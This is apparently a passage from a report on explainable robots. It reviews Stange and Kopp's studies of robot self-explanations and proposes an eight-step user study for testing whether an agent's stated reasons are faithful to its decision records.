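Studies of behaviour that puzzles people report more positive results. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, Stange and Kopp point out that users who do not understand a robot may suspect that it is faulty or even deliberately refusing to cooperate. They consider a home companion robot with its own needs, such as social contact and energy. Each need leads to a strategy and then to an action, so the robot may approach, without being asked, someone who has just come in.

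Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, showed people robot behaviours that varied in how surprising and how desirable they were. Every type of explanation made the behaviour seem more understandable and more desirable. Stating the action alone worked about as well as giving a reason alone, and combining the two worked best. A robot combining them might say, "I came over because I wanted company."

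These results suggest that explanations help more with surprising behaviour than with routine actions, though the studies differ in too many ways to establish this. If a robot can make its behaviour seem more desirable merely by naming the action, a higher rating is poor evidence that people understood why it acted. Users may also be slower to correct undesirable behaviour when an explanation makes it seem more desirable.

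Stange and Kopp found in *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021) that a robot should explain undesirable behaviour after acting rather than before. Their *Effects of Referring to Robot vs. User Needs in Self-Explanations* (2021) examined whether the robot should cite its own needs or the user's. A robot should cite the user's needs only if they influenced its choice, no matter how well people receive the explanation.

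The people in the 2020 study watched the robot without interacting with it. Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, built a version on the humanoid robot Pepper that users can question. When a user asks about an action, the robot traces it back through its own decision process, and the user can then ask for more detail. In a laboratory trial, the prototype behaved naturally and explained itself when asked. The trial was qualitative, so it shows that the design works but does not measure how much users learned.

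### A test procedure

An assessor could combine these lessons in one test. The steps below assume that the agent keeps decision records and that the assessor can rerun the agent's decisions.

1. Choose the decisions. Include routine, surprising and wrong ones, because explanations may affect each kind differently. Include decisions where the agent had several workable options.
2. Check the answers without any listeners. Compare every stated reason with the record, and replay the decision without that reason, testing reasons in combination where one could hide another. Note missing reasons as well as false ones. If a language model does part of this work, have a person check a sample, since model judges can approve unfaithful accounts.
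3. Prepare four versions: no explanation, a statement of the action alone, the agent's real answer, and a false but plausible answer of the same length. The second controls for the effect that Stange and Kopp found. The false answer shows which measures can detect a wrong reason.
4. Recruit people like the eventual users and assign them to versions at random. Decide in advance which results matter most. If one prediction per person is the main measure, detecting a rise from 60 to 80 per cent correct takes about 80 people per group. With 35 per group, the rise would have to reach about 88 per cent for the same chance of detection.
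5. Test understanding with questions whose answers are in the records, such as "Did the robot consider waiting for the water to fall?" Let people ask follow-up questions in a separate round, and record whether they get the information they wanted.
6. Test prediction in new situations where the true reason and the false one lead to different actions. Run the agent in each situation to obtain the correct answer.
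7. Let people accept or overrule decisions, and report the results for good and bad decisions separately. Then give them the trust questionnaire.
8. Tell those who received false answers what the agent's real reasons were.

In the sixth step, supervisors might predict what the bridge robot will do on a quiet day, with a dry ridge track and a battery too low to reach the depot. Those who were told about the battery should predict that the robot will go home, and those who were told about enemy troops should predict that it will continue. If both groups trust the robot equally but only the first predicts correctly, the assessor should judge the explanations by the predictions. If both groups predict equally well, they probably ignored the explanations or could work out the answer without them, and the assessor needs harder cases.
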